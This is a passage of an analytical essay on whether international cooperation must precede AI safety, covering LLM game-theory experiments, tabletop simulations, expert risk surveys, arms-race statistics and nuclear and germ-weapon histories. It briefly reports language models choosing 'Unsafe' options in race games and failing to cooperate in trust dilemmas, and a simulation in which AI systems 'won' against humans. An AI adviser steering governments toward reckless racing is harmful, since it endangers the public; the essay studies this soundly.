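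Instructions changed the models' behaviour much more than personality seems to change people's. The researchers gave some models one of six descriptions of their company executive's attitude to risk. The rate of Unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious, depending on the model. A government that used such a model as an adviser might therefore get advice that reflects whatever attitude to risk it had written into the instructions.

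It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate comprehension test, an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the effect of changing the game's story depended on which letter stood for which choice. They did not report the comprehension test for the seven models in the main comparison, which may well be better at keeping track of a race.

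Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, which gives a rough test of the prediction that more competitors mean less safety. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4 nano chose it between 83 and 87 percent of the time in all three races. Extra rivals did not steadily increase risk-taking, but the comparison is rough because adding rivals also changed the payoffs.

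### Models in dilemmas where both sides bear the cost

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of language models, and it bears more directly on the precondition claim because each side's choice affects what the other gets. It gave 15 models 1,535 invented scenarios about risks from AI. In one, a defence minister is negotiating with a rival state over drones that kill without human confirmation, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits.

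Across all scenarios, the models failed 39 percent of the time to choose the action that was best for both sides together. This is not necessarily a mistake in a prisoner's dilemma, so the trust dilemmas are more informative. The models cooperated in 47 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas and in only 57 percent of the trust dilemmas.

Some models were less cooperative in the trust dilemmas than in the prisoner's dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the jointly best action in 98 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas but 70 percent of the trust dilemmas, and GPT-5.2's rate fell from 59 to 31 percent. So even if the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman think, AI advisers might recommend racing.

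Cobben and colleagues also changed the games, for example by letting the players communicate, commit themselves or use a mediator. These changes improved results by up to 31 percent, and mediation worked best. This suggests institutions can help players who do not start out cooperative, although models making a single choice in an invented story are very different from governments bargaining over years.

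### Officials and experts in simulated races

Tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies under a moderator's direction, leave much more room for diplomacy. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University helped create one of the best-known, "Intelligence Rising". According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it usually lasts four to five hours and has four teams, which play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek.

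TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The episode shows how quickly well-informed people may turn to confrontation. But the moderator supplied the link between the export ban and war, so an exercise like this cannot show how likely that war would be.

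A participant in two of the AI Futures Project's exercises saw them end in opposite ways. In one, capable American leaders who feared AI organised an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's leaders were capable and feared AI, but the other teams behaved more as one might expect, and the AI systems won easily. The participant thought China had much less leverage than the United States. The contrast suggests that one superpower's willingness to cooperate may achieve little if the other keeps racing. But two games cannot establish a pattern, and a pause can succeed in a game only if the rules or the moderator allow it to.

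The research organisation RAND runs a series of crisis simulations called "Day After AGI". *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how participants face a sudden crisis for American security and discuss it in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, with policymakers, researchers and people from industry. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations. They are meant to work out how the United States should prepare, so they are better evidence about how American decision-makers think than about whether cooperation makes AI safer.

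### How experts rate the danger of racing

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI over the five years to 2030 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states in a race rush to release unsafe systems.

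The experts scored the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, tied for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they estimated a 16.6 percent chance that racing would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were, compared with 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities and 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks.

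The threshold for "catastrophe" in this survey is fairly low. More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy would qualify. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for 2030. The survey shows that experts take racing seriously, but not that they put the chance of human extinction at one in six.

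Only experts in a given risk rated it, and people who study races may be unusually worried about them. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 percent.

The experts also estimated that if organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, the chance of racing causing a catastrophe would fall from 16.6 to about 7 percent, a drop of nearly three fifths. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell by a little over two fifths, to 12 percent.

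This seems to support the modest version of the precondition claim, that cooperation helps but is not strictly necessary for safety. However, the survey did not specify what the efforts would be. Some experts may have imagined stricter national laws and others a treaty between the United States and China, so their answers cannot show whether unilateral measures would be enough.

For nearly all 24 risks, the experts gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought users and the wider public were the most exposed to harm but had much less responsibility for preventing it. Saeri and colleagues doubt that developers will act on their responsibility voluntarily, because a company that slows down bears the whole burden while everyone shares the benefit. Governments can change those incentives for companies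 under their own laws. But the race crosses borders, and Saeri and colleagues conclude that such risks may need international coordination.

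## Statistical studies of arms races and war

Political scientists have used about two centuries of real arms races and disputes to test whether arms races lead to war. They usually define a race by how fast both sides' military spending grows. They then list disputes in which one state threatened or used force against another, and compare how often the disputes that followed a race became wars with how often the others did.

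Statistical studies of arms races and war test one of the dangers that critics of racing describe, that one side attacks the other. They do not test whether rushing makes a technology harder for its owner to control, and they leave out accidents such as a laboratory leak or a missile launched by mistake unless a war follows.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist and pacifist, began the mathematical study of arms races. According to PRIO's *Lewis F Richardson*, he worked out his model to study the origins of the First World War. Let *x* and *y* be the levels of arms of two states. They change over time as follows:

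d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back. The grievances, *g* and *h*, lead each state to arm regardless of what arms the other has.

Suppose the two states are identical, with *a* = 1 and *g* = 10. If *k* is 0.5, each stops at 20 units of arms, where the threat and the grievance (0.5 × 20 + 10) balance the burden. If *k* is 0.8, each stops at 50. If *k* is 1 or more, they never stop. In general, the states stop building up arms only if *ab* is greater than *kl*.

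Halving both grievances halves the level of arms at which the two states settle. But if *k* is above 1 and both already have arms, removing the grievances entirely does not stop the race, because fear of the other side's weapons is enough to sustain it, as in the security dilemma.

Richardson's equations have no term for war, and one critic told him that endless growth in armaments might just as well lead to bankruptcy as to war. Richardson also found that historians had mentioned an arms race before only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he suspected that they had missed some. The economist Ron Smith writes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that nobody can test the model without first deciding what its terms stand for. Later researchers mostly set the equations aside and counted disputes.

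### How the counting changed the answer

*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace 1979) started the modern argument about arms races and war. It examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each state's military spending, took its rate of increase before the dispute, and multiplied the two states' rates together. He counted a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

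Critics found serious faults in Wallace's index. He never published it, so others could not reproduce it. Multiplying the two states' growth rates also blurs the difference between a race and a one-sided build-up. The product is 100 if both states' spending grows by 10 percent a year, but also if one state's grows by 25 percent and the other's by 4.

The bigger problem was that most of the support for Wallace's result came from the two world wars. He split each war into pairs of opposing states and counted every pair as a separate case, so a war between three powers and three others would become nine cases. He even included the fighting between the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, near the end of a war that had already driven up military spending everywhere. Two countries that began fighting that late would almost certainly look as if they had been in an arms race.

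Paul Diehl repeated the test in 1983 with a different index and different rules for coding the cases. In one version, 3 of the 13 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (23 percent), compared with 9 of the 73 other disputes (12 percent). Wallace had counted 23 wars after a race. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as Diehl's about three times in ten. Diehl concluded that there was no apparent relationship between arms races and war.

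Michael Horn's 1987 dissertation, *Arms races and the international system*, used a new measure based on a theoretical model of racing. It found a moderate link, with races slightly raising the likelihood of war.

Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) then combined the rival measures and lists of disputes. The link between arming and war was positive and statistically significant whichever measure or list she used, and leaving out the controversial world-war pairs made little difference. The table includes her test of Diehl's measure on all militarised disputes between major states.

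| Study | Became wars after a race | Became wars without a race |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl's and Sample's figures differ less than their conclusions do. In both studies, about a quarter of disputes that followed an arms race became wars. However, Sample had three times as many disputes, and a smaller share of those without an arms race became wars. If Diehl's percentages had come from as many disputes as Sample's, the difference between disputes with and without an arms race would just have passed the usual test of statistical significance.

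Sample's figures are the most believable of the three. They suggest that a dispute was about three times as likely to become a war if an arms race came first. Still, about three quarters of the disputes that followed a race ended without war, and more than half of the wars in Sample's table did not follow a race. An arms race seems to be a warning sign, but a far less reliable one than Wallace's figures implied.

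### Could arms races also prevent disputes?

All three counts begin with a dispute, so they leave out any dispute that deterrence prevents. This biases them against deterrence, the idea that a state will not challenge a well-armed rival.

Suppose 100 pairs of states race and 100 don't. The racing pairs have 10 disputes, 3 of which become wars, and the others have 50 disputes, 5 of which become wars. A researcher who looked only at disputes would find that 30 percent became wars after a race and 10 percent without one, even though the racing pairs fought fewer wars overall.

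*Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) avoided this problem by identifying arms races whether or not a dispute followed. It studied "strategic rivals", states whose leaders regarded each other as enemies, from 1816 to 1993. Rivals in an arms race were more likely than other rivals to have disputes and to go to war. So arms races did not seem to prevent conflict, at least among states that were already enemies.

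The pattern may have changed after 1945. Reviewing this research in a study of Greece and Turkey, Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou report that Sample's work links arms races between major powers to war only before that date. Sample extended the test to smaller states in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002), and the contrast between the two periods largely held.

Sample's later findings suggest that nuclear weapons may be part of the reason. When two countries can destroy each other, a few more missiles may frighten a government without making war more attractive. But major powers have fought each other so rarely since 1945 that statistics can hardly separate the effect of nuclear weapons from the effects of everything else that changed.

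The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the evidence from after 1945 seems the better guide to whether an AI race between them would end in war. That evidence is reassuring only as long as nuclear deterrence works. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to defeat deterrence, and if he is right, the record from before 1945 may become relevant again.

The newest large study, *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), also covers the nuclear age. It combined spending data for 161 countries with a record of every armed conflict since 1948 that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year. The study found no increase in conflict in the first few years after a country raised its military spending. Ten years after a 12 percent rise, a typical yearly change, conflict was 2 percent less likely than average. This is a fall of about half a percentage point, since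 countries were in conflict in 26 percent of the years studied.

Countries that expect a war often arm for it, which makes arms look more dangerous than they are. Benmelech and Monteiro argue that their estimate therefore understates how much spending deters. But other influences could make the estimate overstate deterrence. For example, a country that grows richer may spend more on its army and also have fewer civil wars, even if the army deters nobody.

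The study is also a weak test of arms races, because most of the conflicts were civil wars. Across countries, military spending had no discernible effect on wars between states. For pairs of countries, higher joint spending had no significant effect on direct fighting. It reduced conflict after ten years only when indirect conflict, such as support for the other country's enemies, was included, and that result rests on 61 conflicts. Joint spending can also rise when only one of the two countries is arming. These findings count against the idea that any military build-up soon leads to war, but they are little evidence of what happens when two rivals build up against each other.

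Larger military budgets did make wars deadlier. A 12 percent rise in military spending was associated with 1.8 percent more battle deaths a year, although the country that spent more lost fewer of its own people.

### Hostile states both arm and fight

The hardest problem is working out what causes what. Two governments that hate each other are likely both to buy weapons and to go to war, so arms races and wars would occur together even if the weapons made no difference.

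A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 30 percent of disputes between bitter enemies become wars and only 5 percent of other disputes do, whether or not there is a race. Suppose also that bitter enemies account for 40 of the 50 disputes that follow a race, but only 25 of the 200 that do not. Then 25 percent of the disputes that follow a race become wars, compared with 8 percent of the rest. These percentages are almost the same as Sample's, even though arms races cause no wars in this example.

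*Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) responded to Sample by calling for tests of whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. It would be direct if the build-up itself led leaders to attack, perhaps before the other side grew too strong. It would be indirect if, for example, the race brought hawkish politicians to power and they later chose war. It would be spurious if hostility caused both the race and the war.

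If the arms themselves make war more likely, two states that still loathe each other could make themselves safer by agreeing to limit arms, which would favour the agreement-first version of the precondition claim over the trust-first version. If hostility alone causes war, limiting arms would not prevent it, and the rivals would have to improve their relations, much as the trust-first version holds.

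The evidence suggests that hostility explains much of the link between arms races and war, but not all of it. Gibler and colleagues compared rivals only with other rivals, which removes some of the difference in hostility, and still found more wars after arms races. They also found that arms races were associated with both the start of disputes and their escalation to war, using a statistical model that treats these as separate steps. Nioutsikos and colleagues cite other studies in which arms races play a secondary but important part within rivalries, as well as work by Sample in which build-ups before 1946 were associated with escalation independently of rivalry.

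But "rivalry" is a rough measure of hostility. One standard list counts Greece and the Ottoman Empire (later the early Turkish republic) as strategic rivals continuously from 1827 to 1930. Relations must have been much worse in some of those years than in others, and a researcher using the list cannot tell whether an arms race or a sudden rise in hatred came before a war.

A related objection is that states arm because they already see a war coming. In the historical study *Anticipating War?* (2016), Sample found that states do anticipate war, but called this "theoretically trivial" for wars that grew out of existing conflicts over territory. Proponents of the "steps-to-war" thesis argue that territorial disputes seldom lead to war unless governments take further steps, such as building up arms.

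Greece and Turkey also allow a comparison of the same two countries at different levels of hostility. Both built up their forces at times between 1930 and 1956, mostly because of the crisis in Europe and then the early Cold War, and they had no militarised disputes with each other. Between 1866 and 1924, when Greece and the Ottoman Empire were bitter enemies, they had 14 disputes, including three wars. Nioutsikos and colleagues found only one period between those dates, 1910 to 1913, when both countries' total military spending grew unusually fast. Only two of the 14 disputes came during that period or soon after it. Hostility seems to have mattered more than spending in this case, though one pair of countries is too little evidence to settle the question.

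The same rivalry nearly led to a war that the arms would have helped cause. After losing to the Greek navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman Empire set out to buy two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the day. Greece ordered its own, but the Ottoman ships would arrive first. The Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, and the head of the general staff, Ioannis Metaxas, began seriously considering an attack before they did. The two countries were already enemies, but the delivery dates gave Greece a reason to attack at that moment. Nioutsikos and colleagues judge that only the outbreak of the First World War prevented an attack, because Britain seized the Ottoman ships for its own fleet.

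Critics of racing fear that a state expecting to lose the race to advanced AI would react the same way. A count of disputes would not show this danger, because it would list the Greek–Ottoman crisis of 1914 as a dispute that did not become a war.

### Bigger stockpiles and new inventions

The dreadnought race was mainly a race in the quality of weapons. The political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished such races from races in quantity, in which each side tries to get more of the weapons both already have. He thought races in quantity were more likely to end in war, partly because they become a heavier burden the longer they last.

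Most of the statistical studies measure growth in total military spending, which suits races in quantity. The race to advanced AI is a technology race, in which being first may matter more than quantity. A new invention can change the balance between two states even if their budgets barely change. Nioutsikos and colleagues also measure spending per soldier to try to account for quality, but they call this measure imperfect and note that researchers have done too little to connect races in quantity with races in quality.

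Even the spending figures are unreliable. Miriam Barnum and colleagues built a new worldwide dataset because the existing ones have gaps, contradict one another, and use different currencies and methods of calculation (ICPSR's *New tool enables more robust research on world military spending*). Military spending would be a worse measure of an AI race, because private companies build most AI and a country could race towards superintelligence without any change in its military budget.

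## Weapons built in fear of a rival: the atomic bomb, the missile gap and Soviet germ weapons

Unlike counts of wars, histories of particular weapons can show what governments believed about their rivals and how those beliefs affected the care they took with a dangerous technology. The United States built the atomic bomb because it feared a German one, and later hurried to build missiles because it feared a Soviet lead. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons program after signing a ban, partly because it expected the United States to cheat. In each case the builders were wrong about the rival, though some of them had good reasons for their beliefs.

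### The race against a German bomb

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. Physicists soon saw that each split might free enough neutrons to cause more splits, a chain reaction that could power a bomb. Governments reacted quickly, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). On 29 April 1939 German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started a secret project straight afterwards.

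That August, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt urging the United States to look into such a bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard had written most of it. According to *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007), some of Einstein's letters named Carl von Weizsäcker, a physicist with close ties to the German government who would know that a bomb was possible. In Britain, the exiled physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls argued that no shelter could protect people from a German bomb, so the best defence was to threaten Germany with another. Frisch later said that the idea was "reasonably obvious" and that some German scientists had probably had it too.

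In June 1942 Germany decided not to pursue a full atomic bomb programme. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) gives three reasons. A bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. It would use materials and workers that other weapons needed. And Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist on the project, could not guarantee that a chain reaction would stop. German scientists kept working on a small reactor but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

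The United States made a serious effort to build an atomic bomb only after Germany had given up. By Ord's figures, it spent $15 million in the three years before September 1942 and about $1.8 billion, more than 99 percent of the total, in the three years after. The Allies could have learned that Germany had given up, but they did surprisingly little spying on the German project until after the Normandy landings of 1944.

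Belfield thinks it was a mistake to race. The Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, never had to deter a German bomb, and it mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. A government at peace would have found it hard to justify spending 0.4 percent of national income in a year on an unproven weapon. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, the prospects for international control might have been much better. These are guesses, but the one about peacetime spending seems sound, since the United States hesitated for three years even with Europe at war.

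Ord judges the decision by what people knew at the time, and finds that racing was a reasonable way to keep Hitler from being the only leader with a bomb. The threat was real, since German scientists had worked out by July 1940 that plutonium could make a bomb, and by April 1942 their experimental reactor was producing more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before an American one did. Germany also spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, so it could probably have afforded a bomb. Its main weakness was a shortage of outstanding scientists, many of whom the Nazis had driven out. Ord accepts that signs of the American work slightly sped up the German project, which probably made a German bomb more likely.

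Their two readings are closer than they look, because Belfield grants that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", given what they knew at the time. A calculation with made-up numbers shows how both can be right. Suppose a German monopoly on the bomb would have been ten times as bad as the arms race an American bomb might start, and that building the American bomb would prevent the monopoly. Building is then the better choice as long as the chance of a German bomb is above 10 percent. In 1940, with a German project under way, a higher estimate was sensible. By the end of 1944 the chance was close to zero, so the original argument for building the bomb no longer held.

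Hardly anyone acted on the change. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, learned from a British colleague in the autumn of 1944 that there was no German programme to deter, and promptly resigned. Belfield takes this account from the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, who says that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave and that the authorities threatened him with deportation to keep him from revealing why. A reader of Belfield's essay adds that the other scientists at Los Alamos had access to the same information. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the work continued, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Anyone who proposes racing to build advanced AI and stopping if the rival drops out has to explain why people would be more likely to stop this time.

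Einstein's letter may have mattered less than its fame suggests. A study of Szilard by Katja Grace, summarised in MIRI's *New report*, found that the committee Roosevelt set up in response does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American effort. Ord credits a British report of July 1941, which the head of the American committee filed away until the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to ask why nobody had answered it. But the British had started work because they feared a German bomb, so that fear still lay behind the American effort.

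### What the rivals knew about each other

Better American intelligence might have ended the race early, but only if Germany had stayed unaware of the American project's growth. Ord thinks some American scientists might have stopped if they had learned in 1942 that Germany had given up. He also thinks Germany would very likely have expanded its project if it had learned how the American one was growing. One reason is that nobody knew in 1942 whether a bomb would take years or decades, so a rival's large investment was a sign that it could be built soon. The game models described earlier, which assume that everyone knows the technology is possible, leave this out. The Soviet Union enlarged its programme after its spies reported that others were working on a bomb, and again after the bombing of Hiroshima showed that one worked.

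Ignorance about a rival's progress caused trouble too. In December 1942 American scientists got a reactor running and realised that its radioactive products could poison an enemy's food. They feared that Germany had reached this stage years earlier and had been storing poison ever since. By mid-1943 some of the leading physicists were worried enough to work out which radioactive substances would make the best poison and how to spread it. They stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to attempt such an attack. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams are safest when they know nothing about each other, but Ord offers this episode as a case where ignorance made things more dangerous.

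Secrecy probably slowed Germany down. Szilard persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish the finding that graphite works well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and never discovered their error, so they relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But secrecy also kept outside experts from checking the safety of the American project.

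### Could a test set the atmosphere on fire?

In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, noticed that a bomb would create temperatures never before reached on Earth. Great heat makes light nuclei fuse, and fusion releases more heat. If a bomb set off fusion in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea, the reaction might spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. By Compton's later account, quoted by Ord, he feared the bomb more than he feared Germany, and thought it "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending the human race.

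Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere depended on how fast fusing nitrogen heats the air around it and how fast hot electrons lose energy by giving off radiation. If the losses are larger than the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out. New calculations convinced Teller and the others that it would die out, and that a runaway reaction had seemed possible only because Teller's first assumptions were so pessimistic.

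Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, wrote up the argument in 1946. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes their conclusion that the losses always exceed the gains, even on "rather extravagant assumptions" about how readily nitrogen reacts. They were still troubled that the safety factor, their term for the ratio of losses to gains, fell to about 1.6 as the temperature rose. But the bombs of the time could not come close to producing such temperatures in a large enough volume of air, and a further cooling effect would have helped to put out a bigger fireball.

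*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that the paper still mentioned a remote chance of the reaction spreading in some more complicated way, and that it called for further work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experiments behind it. By then the United States had already exploded several bombs. Also in 1946, the physicist Hans Bethe published an article explaining why bombs could not ignite the air or the oceans.

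Compton's limit of three in a million comes from a later interview with the writer Pearl Buck, in which he reportedly added that the calculations had put the chance slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* questions whether any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. The physicists had argued that a runaway fire was impossible. Any remaining risk came from the possibility that they had made a mistake, which calculations about nitrogen could not measure.

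Ord praises the team for taking the danger seriously and assigning some of its best people to study it, but thinks they did so under poor conditions. Secrecy ruled out even the external review that an ordinary academic paper gets, though the danger was to the whole world. The scientists also had a motive to find the bomb safe, because their country wanted it. And arguably no single nation, let alone a handful of physicists, had the right to decide for everyone that the check was thorough enough.

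He suggests that the project could have told one group to make the strongest possible case against the test, and asked another to study the problem separately to see whether it reached the same answer for the same reasons. Neither step would have required a treaty, or even an end to secrecy. That favours the modest version of the claim that cooperation must come first, which accepts that a state can do useful safety work alone. But a state acting alone cannot remove the third problem, which is that it is risking other people's lives.

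German scientists had a similar worry about fission. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that Heisenberg gave no final answer when asked whether a chain reaction could be kept under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought of the Earth turning into a glowing star. Belfield counts this among the reasons for the German decision. It is unclear how much it influenced the decision, because Speer also recalled that Hitler saw little profit in the project and joked about the danger. If it did, it would be an odd example of the self-interested restraint in the models above, where a state holds back without any agreement because it fears the technology.

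### Castle Bravo and the limits of calculation

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Ord, the designers predicted an explosion equal to 5 megatons (million tons) of TNT, but it produced 15 megatons. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) puts the prediction at 6 megatons, as does the Nuclear Weapon Archive, which gives an expected range of 4 to 8. The explosion was almost double the top of that range.

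The Bravo team knew more about fusion than the physicists of 1942 and spent much longer on its calculation, yet it was still wrong by a factor of three. Ord is therefore not sure the 1942 team could claim less than a 1 percent chance of a major error in its own check, and he would demand at least that much confidence when everyone's life is at stake.

The comparison with Bravo is fair up to a point. Designers predicting a yield need a precise number, so an error in either direction makes the prediction wrong. The ignition check only had to show that energy losses would exceed energy gains, and the physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Bravo is good evidence that excellent scientists can be badly wrong about a new weapon, but weaker evidence that the ignition argument was unreliable.

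*Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) shows that most accounts of the error, including Ord's, are wrong to blame lithium-7. Those accounts say the designers treated lithium-7, the heavier of the two kinds of lithium atom in the bomb's fuel, as inert when it actually fed the explosion. Scientists did know little about lithium-7 at the time, and their estimate of one key reaction rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when Los Alamos simulated the test with modern programs, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. The Livermore laboratory's separate programs gave similar results.

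Bates and Chadwick can only speculate about the real cause, which may have been errors in the equations for how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure. Weapons were developing so fast in the mid-1950s that few documents explain how scientists resolved the discrepancy at the time, and the reason may never be fully understood. Haste did harm here that the race models leave out, because a team in a hurry may correct a dangerous error without recording what it was, and later teams cannot learn from it.

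Secrecy hurt people more directly. The bomb went off on a coral reef and threw up huge amounts of radioactive debris. The government evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 American personnel, but did not move the people of Rongelap, 110 miles away, until two days after the test. The fallout also reached 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area. According to the National Security Archive, the navy had drawn that area to stop enemies from gathering information, not to protect health. The crew had no warning of the test, and American specialists later refused, for security reasons, to tell Japanese doctors what the radioactive ash contained. One of the fishermen died that September from liver disease, which radiation may have made worse.

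Protests followed around the world, and India's prime minister called for a halt to testing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea within two months of the explosion. They argued that the United States was ahead and that Moscow could catch up by breaking the halt. Aschenbrenner makes much the same argument against an early treaty on AI.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), more than a year before the United States did. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later the Gaither Report, a secret American study, warned of a "missile gap". With enough missiles, the Soviets could destroy most American bombers in a surprise attack and leave the United States unable to strike back.

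Ellsberg worked on this problem at RAND, and Belfield draws on his memoir. In the summer of 1958, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960 or 1961, with thousands to follow. In June 1961, a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four, at a time when the United States had about forty.

Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had helped to cause the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", although the Soviets had decided in 1958 against a rapid build-up. So the Americans went wrong partly by believing a rival, which is the opposite of what people in this debate usually mean by distrust. They readily believed the boast because it fitted their assumptions about Soviet aims. The US Army and Navy had doubts about the gap, but other officials sidelined them.

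Learning that the Soviets had only four missiles also changed Ellsberg's view of their intentions. They could have built many more in the years after their first test, the only period when they might have been able to disarm the United States by surprise, and they had chosen not to. For Ellsberg, this undermined the belief that they were set on world conquest as Hitler had been, and so lowered his estimate of enmity, in the sense used earlier.

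The United States carried on building missiles despite the new estimate. The government classified the estimate above Top Secret, so few people knew that the gap was a myth. Belfield estimates that the scare brought the large-scale deployment of ICBMs forward by about five years. Officials might have slowed down if they had learned the truth in 1957, before the programme gained momentum. But they may have wanted a lead whatever the Soviets did, in which case the two sides were in a prisoner's dilemma and better information alone could not have stopped the build-up.

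Revealing the truth also carried risks. In October 1961, four days after Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, signalled in a speech that Washington knew the Soviets were behind. Belfield thinks the speech humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later, when Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. Nine days after the speech, the Soviets carried out the largest nuclear test in history, which Belfield describes as a response. That claim looks weaker, because nine days may be enough to time a test but not to build such a bomb.

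American intelligence had made a similar error a few years earlier. Between 1954 and 1957 it estimated that the Soviets had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviets had 30 of these bombers, the M-4, in 1956 and built only 93 in all. Design flaws kept the M-4 from reaching the continental United States.

### Soviet germ weapons and the Sverdlovsk leak

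President Nixon announced the end of the American germ-weapons programme on 25 November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 both the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Soviet officials believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat. The Soviet Union then violated the convention itself and, by Belfield's account, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

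Nixon had done what advocates of restraint hope a careful state will do, but the Soviets did not believe it. That is a reason to rely on restraint that others can check rather than on goodwill or one side's example. But the mistaken belief explains only part of what the Soviets did. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* traces Soviet work on an anthrax vaccine back to 1935. After the Second World War, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the Soviets also set up a plant to produce anthrax, long before any treaty banned such production. By the 1970s many officials and institutes had a stake in the programme, and Belfield notes that they lobbied for it to grow.

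In April 1979, people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. Files published by the National Security Archive show that the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first doubted the American account. He spent years asking to investigate there, and the Russian government let a team in after the Soviet Union collapsed.

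In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) worked out what had happened even though the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. They interviewed families, read gravestones and mapped where 66 of the victims had been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

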